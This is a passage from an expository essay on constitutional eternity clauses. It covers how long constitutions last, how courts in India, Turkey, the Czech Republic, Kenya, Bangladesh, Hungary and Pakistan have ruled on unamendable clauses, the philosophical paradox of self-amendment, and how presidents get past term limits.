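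A falling hazard rate makes survival for centuries more plausible, but there is no evidence that it can fall as far as the million-year row requires. The main analysis by Elkins and colleagues covers a combined 12,454 years of constitutional life across countries. Even if no constitution had ended in that time, the data would still be consistent with a yearly hazard rate of 0.02%, which is about three hundred times the rate that row requires.

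### What shortens a constitution's life

Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a president or prime minister who wants more power than it allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In their model, crises make leaders more tempted to replace a constitution this way. Other politicians and citizens may be able to stop them, and an easy amendment procedure may make replacement unnecessary, because the leader can change the one rule and keep the rest.

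The statistics partly support this account. Other things being equal, a coup roughly doubles the risk that a constitution ends, and defeat in war raises it by about half. Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the previous five years raises the risk by around 12%. The risk is more than 40% lower where a court can review whether laws comply with the constitution. Approval by referendum or by an elected convention seems to help in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum shows little about what people think. Still, more than half of all constitutions survive even the major shocks.

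Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects on how long constitutions lasted. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If this is right, drafters who want a constitution to last should make it fairly easy to change, whereas an eternity clause makes the provisions it covers impossible to amend.

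In their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the three researchers modified the finding. According to Petersen and Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law*, the new version is that constitutions last longest when they are neither very easy nor very hard to amend. The book also found that constitutions last longer if more people take part in making them and if the text is more detailed.

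### Do amendment rules matter at all?

The 70% and 13% figures depend on a score for how easy each constitution was to amend. Elkins and colleagues estimated which procedures went with frequent amendment, then scored each constitution by its procedures alone. The score is meaningful only if procedures affect how often politicians amend. In 2015 two of the three researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, concluded from a study of 790 constitutions that procedures don't have this effect. None of the procedural rules they tested had a statistically significant effect, and some seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect.

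Amendment culture mattered more than amendment procedure. Garoupa and Botelho quote a definition of this culture, roughly the attitudes people share about whether amendment is desirable, regardless of the proposal or the pressure for it. Some countries treat constitutional amendment as routine, while others see it as close to sacrilege. Two countries with identical procedures could therefore amend their constitutions at very different rates.

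The political scientist George Tsebelis disagrees. He measures how hard a constitution is to amend by counting the bodies whose consent an amendment needs and working out how much they would have to agree on. He argues that strict procedures keep amendments rare, while some countries with lax procedures amend constantly and others hardly ever, depending on their politics. A linear statistical test will miss this pattern. Tsebelis also gives important amendments more weight than trivial ones and leaves out dictatorships, where the government may ignore the constitution. In his data on 103 democracies, strict procedures go with fewer amendments, and the link is strongest for the most important ones.

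Some of the disagreement may come from how amendment difficulty is measured. Garoupa and Botelho compared several published indices and found that they agreed less than they should if they measured the same thing. Their own index illustrates the problem, because it ranks Denmark's procedure as the easiest of the 37. A Danish amendment has to pass two successive parliaments, with an election in between, and then win a referendum with the support of at least 40% of the whole electorate. Denmark last amended its constitution in 1953.

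Tsebelis has the better argument about democracies. It would be strange if requiring approval from three-quarters of the American states made no difference to which amendments pass, and he also explains why others found weak results. But he chose countries that respect their constitutions, and an eternity clause depends most on whether the government does so. His results don't apply to governments willing to ignore the rules, which are the ones that drafters of eternity clauses usually have in mind.

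### Does an eternity clause help a constitution survive?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether unamendable clauses affect how long constitutions last. Hein raised the question in 2019, noting that scholars knew very little about the practical effects of entrenchment clauses. His follow-up work covered court decisions rather than lifespans.

An eternity clause could plausibly lengthen or shorten a constitution's life. It may shorten it by leaving a blocked majority with no lawful option except to replace the whole document. Vargas replaced the constitution when he faced an ordinary term limit, and a leader who faces an unamendable one has even more reason to do so. This danger is smaller if the clause covers only a few subjects and the rest of the text is easy to amend, as in Germany, which has passed more than sixty amending laws.

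On the other side of the argument, Elkins and colleagues describe how officials and citizens who would resist a president's power grab are reluctant to move first, because resisting alone is dangerous and useless. A written constitution helps them by defining what counts as a violation, so that each can expect others to react to the same event. A clear eternity clause could do this especially well. If the constitution permanently bans extending the presidential term, people don't have to debate whether a particular extension is acceptable. A clause that protects the constitution's "spirit", as Norway's does, is much less useful for this purpose.

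A simple comparison of constitutions with and without eternity clauses would not show whether the clauses help constitutions last. More than half of the constitutions written between 1989 and 2013 have one, so the group with clauses includes many young constitutions. Drafters also tend to write such clauses after a dictatorship or civil war, when a new constitution is in unusual danger, and this could make a useful clause look harmful. But parties that already agree on the basics may find it easy to pass an eternity clause, and the clause could then get credit for the survival of a constitution they would have kept anyway.

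Petersen and Chatziathanasiou see this problem, known as omitted-variable bias, throughout the field. Their example is the finding that detailed constitutions last longer. Politicians who get on well may both write more detailed constitutions and be less inclined to replace them, in which case the detail itself doesn't make constitutions last. Researchers can't assign eternity clauses to countries at random, as they assign drugs to patients in a medical trial. They can adjust for wealth, war and ethnic divisions, but not for factors they haven't thought of or can't measure, such as political culture. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton added historical case studies to their book for this reason. The cases strengthened the finding about broad participation but did little to support the one about detail.

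A better test would compare the lifespans of paired constitutions from the same decade and region, with similar histories, where only one of each pair has an eternity clause. Good pairs would be hard to find. The test would also measure how long the constitution lasted, whereas the drafters cared about how long the protected rule lasted. The French ban on abolishing the republic has outlived two constitutions, but a lifespan study would record only that those constitutions ended.

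## Do courts enforce unamendable clauses?

European courts usually let constitutional amendments stand. Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* examines 153 decisions that European constitutional and supreme courts gave on the validity of amendments between 1945 and 2016. How democratic the country was, how politicised its judicial appointments were and how fragmented its party system was explained the results better than whether an entrenchment clause was involved, what the case was about, what kind of procedure had brought it to court or whether the country had a communist past. Hein classes most of the annulments as "democracy-adverse" activism.

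Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* covers 114 decisions from the same period. In 28 of them, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990, the judges annulled an amendment because of an entrenchment clause. Hein considers about a third of the 28 "functional", meaning that they helped protect essentials such as democracy, human rights or the rule of law. He thinks the rest illegitimately restricted the people's right to govern themselves through elected representatives. His estimate implies roughly nine functional annulments across the continent in seventy-one years, some perhaps under clauses weaker than an eternity clause.

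The number of annulments is much less open to dispute than Hein's assessment of them. To classify the cases, he has to decide whether each amendment threatened democracy, which is often what the parties were arguing about in court. Nobody can observe what an annulled amendment would have done, so a ruling that prevented a slow decline may look like needless interference. A count of annulments also leaves out any deterrent effect and, as in Germany, the conditions that judges attach to amendments they uphold.

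These objections weaken the claim that the clauses do little good more than they weaken the charge that judges misuse them. Hein accuses Bulgaria's Constitutional Court of interpreting the constitution's protected provisions too broadly in 2003 to block a reform of the judiciary, and thinks the majority was shielding part of a politicised judicial elite. ConstitutionNet reports that the same court struck down most of another set of amendments in July 2024, after the period Hein's data cover.

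### India's unwritten limit

India's 1950 constitution has no eternity clause, but the Supreme Court holds that parliament may not amend certain principles. India is the best-known case of implicit unamendability, in which judges find a limit on amendments that the constitution's text does not state.

In 1967 India's Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to five, that parliament could not take away fundamental rights. Parliament responded in 1971 with an amendment declaring that it could change any provision of the constitution. That claim was tested in the case of Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, who was fighting a land reform that threatened its property. On 24 April 1973 the court decided, by seven to six, that parliament may amend every article, including those on fundamental rights, but may not alter the constitution's "basic structure".

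The majority reasoned that amending a constitution means changing it while leaving it recognisably the same constitution, so a power to amend does not include a power to destroy. Carl Schmitt had made a similar argument in the Weimar years. It reached India partly through Dietrich Conrad, a German scholar who lectured there in 1965 and whom one of the judges quoted. The judges in the majority gave different lists of what the basic structure contains, though the lists overlapped on points such as democracy, secularism and the supremacy of the constitution. The court has never settled on a final list.

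The next day, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government made one of the dissenters, A. N. Ray, chief justice. It passed over three judges senior to him who had voted with the majority, and all three resigned. In 1975 a lower court voided Gandhi's election for campaign offences. She declared an emergency and jailed opposition leaders, and parliament passed an amendment barring courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment but upheld her election under election laws that parliament had changed retroactively. In 1976 the court held that people detained under the emergency could not challenge their detention in court.

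Parliament then passed an amendment that barred judges from reviewing any amendment. The court struck down that ban in 1980, reasoning that the limit on parliament's amending power was itself part of the basic structure, so parliament could not use that power to remove the limit.

Indian judges have since upheld most of the amendments they have reviewed, including, in 2022, one on job quotas. But in 2015 they struck down an amendment that would have given a commission including the law minister a say in choosing judges. Both houses of parliament had passed it almost without dissent. The ruling restored a system in which senior judges choose new ones.

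India's basic structure doctrine has lasted more than fifty years and has stopped a few amendments. It's harder to argue that the doctrine saved Indian democracy during the emergency, when the court gave way to the government on Indira Gandhi's election and the detentions. The emergency ended because she called an election in 1977 and lost it.

### Turkey and the Czech Republic

In February 2008 the Turkish parliament passed, with 411 votes out of 550, an amendment on equality and the right to education that was meant to let women wear headscarves at university. The Turkish constitution makes the republic's secular character unamendable, but it allows the Constitutional Court to review amendments only for their form, such as whether parliament reached the required majority. To get around this limit, the judges relied on the constitution's ban on even proposing changes to the protected provisions.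 They reasoned that an amendment undermining secularism had not been validly proposed, which is a defect of form.

The judges annulled the amendment that June. According to *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, they described secularism as essential to democracy and a guarantor of religious freedom and equality before the law. But the amendment would have given more religious women access to education, and it's difficult to see how allowing headscarves would have made Turkey less democratic.

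The ban that the court had put beyond parliament's reach survived in practice for little more than two years after the ruling. In 2010 voters approved a government package that enlarged the court from eleven regular members to seventeen. That autumn the national board of higher education told universities to stop turning away women in headscarves, and universities began admitting them without any constitutional amendment to lift the ban.

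The Czech case began when the government lost a confidence vote in March 2009. All the main parties wanted early elections, but the constitution's procedure for dissolving parliament was slow. Parliament therefore passed a one-off constitutional act that shortened its own term and allowed elections in October. The vote was 172 to 9 in the lower house and 56 to 8 in the Senate. Parliament had done the same in 1998 without challenge, but this time a deputy who stood to lose his seat challenged the act in the Constitutional Court.

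The Czech constitution forbids changes to the "essential requirements for a democratic state governed by the rule of law". It lets the court review "laws" and does not mention constitutional acts, but the judges, as guardians of the constitution, claimed the power to review those too. They held that an act written for a single situation was constitutional in form only. They reasoned that the rule of law includes general rules announced in advance, and that parliament had made an exception for itself. They also pointed to the collapse of the Weimar Republic and to how communist governments had kept up an appearance of legality. They annulled the act in September, a month before the planned vote.

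Parliament responded within the month by adopting a general rule allowing three-fifths of the lower house to dissolve it. The politicians did not use the rule that year because they feared another challenge, and the elections took place in 2010 as originally scheduled. The delay probably changed the result. The Social Democrats, who had led the polls, lost much of their support, and a new party called Public Affairs entered parliament.

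In *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, Suteu argues that the court exaggerated the danger. Both houses, the president and the prime minister agreed, and a parliament that shortens its own term is much less suspicious than one that extends it. She is right about the danger, but the judges had a point about one-off exceptions, since a later majority could have used the same device to postpone an election. The case is also the clearest in Europe of politicians obeying such a ruling when nearly all of them disliked it, probably in large part because obeying did them little harm.

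### Kenya stops an amendment but rejects the doctrine

Kenya's courts reached a similar result on narrower grounds. In 2018 President Uhuru Kenyatta made peace with his main rival, Raila Odinga, after a violent election dispute. The two men then promoted constitutional changes known as the Building Bridges Initiative. The bill would have created the office of prime minister and seventy new parliamentary constituencies, among many other changes. Its sponsors presented it as a popular initiative, a procedure that lets citizens propose an amendment by collecting a million signatures.

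In May 2021 Kenya's High Court stopped the bill. Five judges held that the 2010 constitution has a basic structure, as India's does, and that only the people acting as constitution-makers could change that structure. They said this would require civic education, public debate, a constituent assembly and finally a referendum. The Court of Appeal largely agreed that August.

In March 2022 Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the doctrine by six votes to one. The constitution already requires a referendum to change its most important parts, and the majority saw no reason for judges to add another requirement. But the court agreed that a president may not use the popular initiative, which exists for citizens. That ordinary procedural rule was enough to stop the bill, without any principle that would restrict future parliaments. Kenyatta's successor, William Ruto, later used an executive order to create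 the post of "prime cabinet secretary", which resembles one of the offices the bill had proposed.

### Bangladesh strikes down its own eternity clause

Bangladesh acquired an eternity clause in 2011, when parliament passed the 15th Amendment under Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. The new Article 7B protected the preamble, most of the basic rights and several other provisions from amendment, repeal or change "by any other means", as quoted in The Daily Star. One of the protected provisions required government offices to display a portrait of Hasina's father, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, who led the country to independence. Article 7B also covered itself, so no later parliament could lawfully repeal it.

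The same amendment abolished the caretaker system, under which a neutral interim government had run elections since 1996, and removed the need for a referendum on certain constitutional changes. In August 2024 mass protests drove Hasina out of the country. Four months later two High Court Division judges ruled on the amendment in *Dr. Badiul Alam Majumdar & ors Vs. Government of Bangladesh & ors* (Supreme Court of Bangladesh, 2025).

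The judges started from the basic structure doctrine, which Bangladesh's top court had adopted from India in 1989. Article 7 of the constitution says all power belongs to the people and the constitution expresses their will. The judges held that Article 7B contradicted this because it took away later parliaments' power to amend. They also struck down a neighbouring article that treated attempts to overturn the constitution as sedition, calling it vague and a device for establishing authoritarian rule. The judgment restored the caretaker system and the referendum, and left most of the amendment's other changes to the next parliament.

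The judges had used an unwritten limit on amendment to remove a written one. This is less contradictory than it seems because Parliament had added Article 7B using its ordinary amending power, and under Roznai's theory of delegation an agent has no authority to bind its successors. A clause written by the founders would have been much harder to attack on this ground. The timing reflects less well on the court, since Article 7B had been in force for thirteen years and the ruling came only after those who enacted it had fallen from power.

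Three groups of appellants, including the party Jamaat-e-Islami, asked Bangladesh's top court, the Appellate Division, to cancel the whole 15th Amendment, according to ANI's *Bangladesh Court Restores Caretaker Government* (2026), so none of them was defending Article 7B. BSS's *SC upholds HC verdict on 15th Amendment* (2026) reports that the court dismissed all three appeals on 9 July 2026 in identical short judgments. The ruling against Article 7B therefore stands, as Manab Zamin's *বহাল হাইকোর্টের রায়, তত্ত্বাবধায়ক সরকারব্যবস্থা পুনর্বহালের পথ উন্মুক্ত* (2026) confirms. A commentary in the Bangladeshi newspaper Naya Diganta complained that the judges had heard and decided such an important case in less than a week, before publishing their full reasons.

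### Who should police the amenders?

Roznai bases his case for judicial review on his view that parliament is the people's agent. An agent who decides the extent of his own mandate has no real limits, so an independent body, most obviously a constitutional court, has to check whether an amendment exceeds that mandate. On this view, judges who annul an amendment are protecting the people's original decision against their representatives rather than setting themselves above the people. Roznai admits that courts can apply the doctrine selectively to gain power over the other branches, but he thinks his theory limits that danger.

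Suteu finds that countries tend to adopt eternity clauses when their democracies are new or fragile, which is also where governments and courts are most likely to misuse them. Her main example is Turkey, where by one count the authorities banned 27 parties between 1961 and 2019, either as Kurdish separatists who threatened the state's unamendable unity or as Islamists who threatened its unamendable secularism. One of the banned parties, the Welfare Party, had recently led the government. Suteu thinks the bans narrowed what Turkish democracy could mean and, over time, helped President Erdoğan's party dominate it.

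Roznai and Suteu are partly answering different questions. Roznai explains why a court may annul an amendment, but not whether real courts will pick the right ones. Suteu shows that several courts picked badly, though parliaments might have behaved no better without them. Her doubts are more convincing on the evidence from Europe and Turkey, because a defence of democracy that goes wrong about two times in three, on Hein's figures, needs a better justification than a theory of delegation. Her argument is weaker against narrow rulings like that of Kenya's Supreme Court, which stopped a president from misusing a procedure and left the substance open.

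Hein has suggested that a constitution that limits amendment should also let parliament call a constitutional convention by the same majority that an amendment needs, so that politicians who think the judges are wrong can take the question back to the people. This would have suited the Czech parties in 2009, but it would offer little protection against a party that holds such a majority and wants to rewrite the constitution for its own benefit.

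### Replacing the judges

In 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. That was enough to change anything in the old constitution, which had no eternity clause. When the Constitutional Court annulled a retroactive tax later that year, parliament took away most of its power to review budget and tax laws. Some lawyers hoped the court would respond by finding implicit limits on amendment. In July 2011 the court declined, ruling that it could not review the content of amendments.

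By then Fidesz had passed a new constitution using the ordinary amendment procedure. It had also enlarged the court from eleven members to fifteen and changed how parliament nominates judges. In December 2012 the court nevertheless annulled a set of "transitional provisions", ruling that they were not properly part of the constitution. Three months later parliament wrote most of them into the constitution and expressly barred the court from reviewing the content of amendments. Roznai and Tamar Hostovsky Brandes have since argued that courts should judge the combined effect of such changes, because each one may look harmless alone. This advice is most useful to a court that still has independent judges and the power to hear the case.

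A captured court can also use the idea of an unamendable core for new purposes. Halmai (2019) warns that Hungary's court can help the government abandon its European commitments by protecting the country's "constitutional identity".

Governments can also pressure individual judges. In 2017 Bangladesh's Appellate Division annulled a 2014 amendment that let parliament remove judges. Ministers attacked Chief Justice Surendra Kumar Sinha, who left the country within months and resigned. He later wrote that military intelligence had forced him out. But the case was not simply one of judges defending democracy, because the amendment restored a rule from the country's original constitution, as I-CONnect's *Abusive Originalism and the Paradox of the Unconstitutional Original Provision* points out. The court confirmed the annulment in October 2024.

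In *The Most Endangered Branch*, a special issue of a law journal, Pablo Castillo-Ortiz and Roznai discuss when judges should annul amendments aimed at their own courts. They argue that constitutional courts have a duty to defend themselves when an attack on them is also an attack on democracy. But the judges themselves decide which attacks meet that test. India's judges in 2015 and Bangladesh's in 2017 ruled on who could appoint or remove judges, and their own interests probably had some influence on them.

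Pakistan's government recently showed how to avoid such a ruling. Its constitution bars courts from questioning amendments, but in 2015 most Supreme Court judges held that they could still review one that destroyed the constitution's main features. An amendment in October 2024 gave politicians more control over judicial appointments. The 27th Amendment followed in November 2025. The law minister introduced it in the Senate on the day the cabinet approved it, and many members had not seen the full draft beforehand, according to ConstitutionNet's *Shifting the Scales*.

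The amendment created a Federal Constitutional Court, gave it the Supreme Court's constitutional cases and made its decisions binding on the Supreme Court. JURIST's *two Supreme Court justices resign in protest of 27th Constitutional Amendment* (2025) reports that the president swore in the new court's first chief justice within hours of the two resignations. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, notes that the amendment also strengthened the government's influence over appointments and gave the president immunity for life, with some exceptions.

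Four judges of the Islamabad High Court tried to challenge the amendment in the Supreme Court. Officials there refused to accept the petition because the court no longer had jurisdiction, and advised them to try the new court, according to Daily Times' *27th Amendment Case Blocked* (2025). Dawn's *Federal Constitutional Court moved against law that created it* reports that another petitioner went to the new court. To win, he would have to persuade its judges, whom the government had just helped choose, that their own court should not exist.

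## Can a clause that forbids amendment itself be amended?

A government that can lawfully repeal the eternity clause does not need to capture its courts. In the imaginary republic, Article 80 forbids amending Article 9, the ban on a standing army, but nothing protects Article 80 itself. If amendments need a two-thirds majority in parliament, that majority can repeal Article 80 on Monday and Article 9 on Tuesday. Each vote follows the rules in force that day, but together they do what Article 80 prohibited.

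Many constitutions forbid certain amendments but do not protect the prohibition itself from being amended. The political scientist Dag Anckar, in *Dubbla bud vid författningsändring*, gives the example of Guinea-Bissau, where two-thirds of parliament can amend the constitution but may not alter the republic, the unitary state, secularism or the national territory. No article stops the same two-thirds from amending that list. He counts France, Italy, Norway and Brazil among the many others with this problem.

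The United States nearly adopted a clause forbidding amendment in 1861. Albert (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment in Constitutional Democracies*, describes a proposal, meant to keep the slave states in the Union, that would have barred any future amendment letting Congress abolish slavery within a state. Both houses of Congress passed it by two-thirds and states began to ratify it, but the Civil War interrupted the process. The proposal did not forbid its own repeal, so abolitionists could have tried to repeal it and then abolish slavery.

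Albert offers three guesses about why drafters leave the gap open. Drafters may see nothing special about the rules on amendment, may assume that a ban implicitly protects itself, or may not have noticed the gap. Anckar thinks the last is the most likely.

### Ross's contradiction

The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought the trouble went deeper, because no amendment rule can authorise its own amendment. The American philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book on the puzzle, reconstructs the argument using a clause that makes an amendment valid if and only if it meets a stated condition. If the condition is a two-thirds vote, the argument runs like this:

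1. An amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of parliament vote for it.
2. Two-thirds of parliament vote for a new rule, that an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters vote for it.
3. Therefore an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of parliament vote for it.

An amendment with 70% of the vote is valid under line 1 and invalid under line 3. The conclusion of a sound argument cannot contradict one of its premises, so Ross held that the new rule cannot get its validity from the old one.

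Ross's argument seems to help the eternity clause. Article 80 limits the amending power, so it is part of the rule about which amendments are valid. Repealing it would change that rule from "two-thirds, but never Article 9" to "two-thirds", which Ross's argument rules out. But the argument would also rule out a parliament raising its threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters, and legislatures have changed their amendment rules many times without any court objecting on these grounds.

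Suber notes in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox* that most people first respond that the old rule and the new one are never in force at the same time. The old rule has no expiry date, though. Reading it as containing the words "until two-thirds of parliament change this rule" removes the contradiction but makes the rule refer to itself. Ross objected to that as well. According to Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox*, Ross thought that a statement is meaningless if it refers to itself, even if it does so only partly.

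The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered an early version of the argument in a 1964 essay, "Self-Referring Laws". A rule that only regulated its own amendment might well be empty. But an article on amending the whole constitution also sets the procedure for amending all the other articles, so readers know what the procedure is before they apply it to the article itself. Hart also saw no contradiction over time, since the old procedure applies up to the change and the new one after it.

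In his 1969 reply, Ross accepted that countries lawfully change their amendment rules. He explained this by an unwritten, unamendable rule that people must obey the authority set up by the present clause until it names a successor, then obey that successor, and so on. Nobody has ever enacted such a rule, and wanting to avoid a contradiction is not evidence that it exists, though it is a good reason to make one.

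### Valid because people accept it

Hart had already provided the basis for a different answer in *The Concept of Law* (1961), though he didn't apply it to this puzzle. He argued that every legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the shared practice by which officials identify what counts as law. No higher rule makes this one valid. He compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which could not be the wrong length because people had agreed to measure by it.

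In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber applies this to Ross's puzzle. He argues that even if the contradiction is real and nobody can remove it, the new amendment clause is valid law once the necessary people accept it. It is valid even if they ignored the old procedure, although the change is then no longer a self-amendment. The US Constitution became law this way. In *Conclusions and Explorations*, Suber treats Ross's puzzle as a version of the old question of whether an all-powerful god could permanently limit its own power.

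He also thinks it is good that no generation can bind the next irrevocably. An irrevocable rule would give its makers more freedom by taking it from their descendants, so no such rule can exist if every generation is to have an equal share of freedom and as much of it as possible.

Suber's account fits the history of law much better than Ross's does, but it is most useful for judging a vote after the event. Under it, a vote is valid if officials accept it. That gives little help to a judge who has to rule on a new vote, because the judge is one of those officials.

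### Portugal drops its socialism

Portugal tested this between 1976 and 1989. Army officers had overthrown a long dictatorship in April 1974, and before a constituent assembly was elected, they made the parties sign a pact about the future constitution. According to Violante (2023), in *Portugal*, the pact referred to developments that "irreversibly committed the country to a Portuguese socialism". A milder pact replaced it in February 1976, after the radical officers had lost a struggle within the army. The constitution that followed still called for collective ownership of the main means of production, and its Article 83 declared the nationalisations since the revolution irreversible.

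Article 290 listed fifteen unamendable principles, including collectivisation and economic planning. In *Los limites materiales de la revisión constitucional*, the Socialist politician António de Almeida Santos recalls that the assembly adopted the article almost unanimously and with hardly any debate. Only five deputies of the CDS, a conservative party, voted against the item on collectivisation. Yet the CDS was the only party whose draft constitution had put any subjects beyond amendment.

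At first, the Council of the Revolution, a body of military officers, guarded the programme. It could review laws, and the constitution charged it with fidelity to the spirit of the revolution. In 1982, seven years before the promise was formally withdrawn, parliament abolished the council and gave its power of review to a new Constitutional Court. The Socialists and the governing right-wing coalition agreed on the court's design outside parliament to keep the radical left out of the discussion. In 1983 the government opened banking and insurance to private companies. Violante finds that only the Communists seriously resisted such measures, and that the court later approved a broad programme of liberalisation.

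Portugal joined the European Economic Community in 1986, and its two largest parties, the Socialists and the centre-right Social Democrats, agreed to bring the constitution into line with a market economy. Their 1989 revision rewrote the unamendable list. It replaced collectivisation with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership, and democratic planning with economic plans "within the framework of a mixed economy". The same law also made a change that the old list had barred, by allowing the nationalisations to be reversed.

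By 1989, Portuguese lawyers had argued for a decade about whether parliament could legally amend an unamendable clause. Supporters of the "double revision" theory, such as Jorge Miranda, who had sat in the constituent assembly, held that the clause binds parliament only while it remains in the text. Parliament may delete an item from the clause's list of protected rules by one amendment and then change that rule by another. On this view, the clause forces politicians to announce their plans in advance, which gives opponents time to organise. The 1989 revision removed that delay by making both changes at once.

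J. J. Gomes Canotilho, one of the country's leading constitutional scholars, opposed the theory. Botelho (2019), in *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis*, reports that critics have called it a "sly scheme" and a "sleazy escape route". Roznai makes the fullest case against it. Like most German lawyers writing on Article 79(3), he thinks a clause that forbids amendment is itself unamendable, even if it doesn't say so.

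Roznai's reading makes better sense of the text, since every amendment in Portugal already required two-thirds of parliament. But there is little evidence of what the drafters intended, because they barely discussed the question. Some clauses elsewhere expressly forbid their own amendment, which also suggests that leaving out such a protection may sometimes be deliberate.

None of this affected the outcome. The Communists objected but had too few seats to block the revision, and Botelho finds no major disagreement among the other political institutions, scholars or judges. The clause dated from a time when soldiers were dictating terms to the parties, and by 1989 most of the people with the power to defend it wanted to remove it. Portugal then carried out one of the largest privatisation programmes in Europe. As the state sold more banks, it became harder to imagine a court declaring the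 revision void.

The case counts against Ross, because a change he thought a constitution could not authorise became law and has stayed law. It supports Suber only weakly, since almost everyone who mattered agreed. A country whose officials were divided would be a harder test. The rest of the list, now in Article 288, is still in force, and Botelho calls it the longest unamendable clause in the world.

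### Locks on the lock

A few extra words would have protected Article 290 itself from amendment. Honduras's constitution forbids amending the article that contains its ban, and Rwanda's constitution of 2003 ended its article on amendment with the sentence "No amendment to this article is permitted." Anckar finds that such clauses are rare, and he would not recommend them widely because an absolute ban permanently prevents voters from changing the law on a subject. By his count, about two-fifths of non-democracies have absolute bans of some kind, compared with a fifth of democracies.

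If Ross is right about self-reference, a clause that protects itself is partly meaningless, which undermines the best textual defence against a two-step amendment. Hart's reply shows that such a clause can be meaningful. But parliament can still pass a bill repealing it, and someone then has to decide whether the bill or the clause is the law. Bangladesh's Article 7B clearly covered itself, but the judges struck it down.

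Adding a second clause to protect the first does not solve the problem. If Article 81 says that Article 80 may not be amended, parliament can repeal Article 81, then Article 80, then Article 9. Each further clause requires only one more vote, which the same majority can win. If the outermost article protects itself, it has the same weakness as Article 7B.

In *Amending Constitutional Amendment Rules*, Albert (2015) proposes making amendment rules very hard to change rather than permanent. One of his two principles, as Anckar explains, is "relativity", which means that changing the amendment rules should be harder than changing anything else. Canada has five amendment procedures, and changing any of them requires the hardest one, unanimous agreement. Hungary's old constitution lacked this protection. It required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to prepare a new constitution, but a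 two-thirds majority could delete that requirement, and Fidesz did so in 2010.

Albert's other principle, "inter-temporality", is that two majorities should have to agree at different times, ideally about five years apart and with an election in between. This guards against a party that wins two-thirds of the seats once, passes its reform, and raises the threshold to three-quarters so that its successors can't reverse the reform. His model clause requires 75% of the members of both chambers in a first vote and again in a confirming vote, then 60% in a national referendum. It applies the double vote to changes in the clause itself.

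Fidesz, with 68% of the seats in 2010, would have failed the first vote. Portugal's two big parties would probably have passed both votes, since they held 83% of the seats in 1989 and 90% after the next election. Albert's clause would therefore have stopped a single party acting quickly but only delayed a lasting consensus, which is roughly what a democrat should want. But a government could still claim that the clause doesn't apply to what it is doing, or ignore it.

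Some drafters would let a constitutional court make the final decision on whether an amendment is valid. Anckar points out that the same article must then protect the court's power to review amendments, or parliament will remove that power first, as Hungary's did in 2013. *The inconsistencies of the doctrine of unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2025) objects that judges are justified in overruling elected politicians partly because the people can overrule the judges by amending the constitution. A court that can annul amendments controls the check that was supposed to justify its power.

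### Where the regress stops

Suppose the government printer issues a constitution without Articles 9 and 80, and the defence ministry starts recruiting. A citizen sues. The judge can't settle the case by consulting Article 80, because the dispute is over whether Article 80 still exists. A further article on how to interpret Article 80 would be open to the same doubt. According to Suber, lesser rules get their validity from higher ones, but the highest rule is valid because people accept it. In practice, those people are the printer, the judge, the recruiting officers, and the officials who pay the soldiers.

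Drafters can still influence what these people do. The Brazilian scholar Juliano Benvindo argues for self-enforcing amendment rules, which politicians find it in their own interest to follow. Requiring a long delay or a referendum may also help, because it gives officials a clear reason to refuse a change that skipped that step.

Hart was not consistent about whose acceptance counts. Suber finds passages in *The Concept of Law* that require only the officials' acceptance, others that mention ordinary citizens, and others that insist on both. Portugal's case can't settle this, because its officials accepted the revision and most of its voters kept electing the parties that had made it. The difference matters when the two groups disagree. If officials' acceptance is enough, whoever appoints the officials can decide whether an unamendable clause is amendable. If citizens must also accept the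 change, they need some way to make officials notice when they reject it.

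## How have presidents got past term limits declared unamendable?

No other kind of eternity clause is tested as hard and as often as a presidential term limit, because it binds someone who has unusual power to escape it and gains immediately from doing so. Presidents command the police and the army, and in many countries they also choose the judges and officials who would have to tell them to leave.

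Drafters have the advantage that a term limit is a clear rule, and everyone knows years in advance when the president has to go. But voters may still not want the rule enforced. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes a term limit as a way for a country to restrict its own ability to keep a popular leader. A popular president can therefore claim, perhaps correctly, that the people want a third term.

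### Sixty attempts to stay

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed nearly every country that had presidential term limits at any point after 2000. It found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to end by August 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of that term tried to stay in office, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. Excluding jokes and trial balloons, there were sixty attempts, of which forty succeeded. In 46 of the sixty, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

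| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

The five presidents who got past term limits through a new constitution include Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal, who won the legal right to run again in 2012 but lost the election.

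Presidents choose the method they expect to work, so these rates don't show which method is best. For example, all sixteen attempted amendments to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen to add just one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is probably because presidents strong enough to abolish the limit do so, and weaker ones ask for less.

They also found that none of these presidents simply ignored the constitution, although they cite an earlier study that lists nine such cases between 1870 and 1993. Modern presidents want a legal argument for staying, and courts often provide one. Judges played some part in 30% of the successful attempts. Only Colombia's court stopped a president. In 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe, ruling that such a large change would need a constituent assembly. Uribe stepped down even though he was extremely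 popular.

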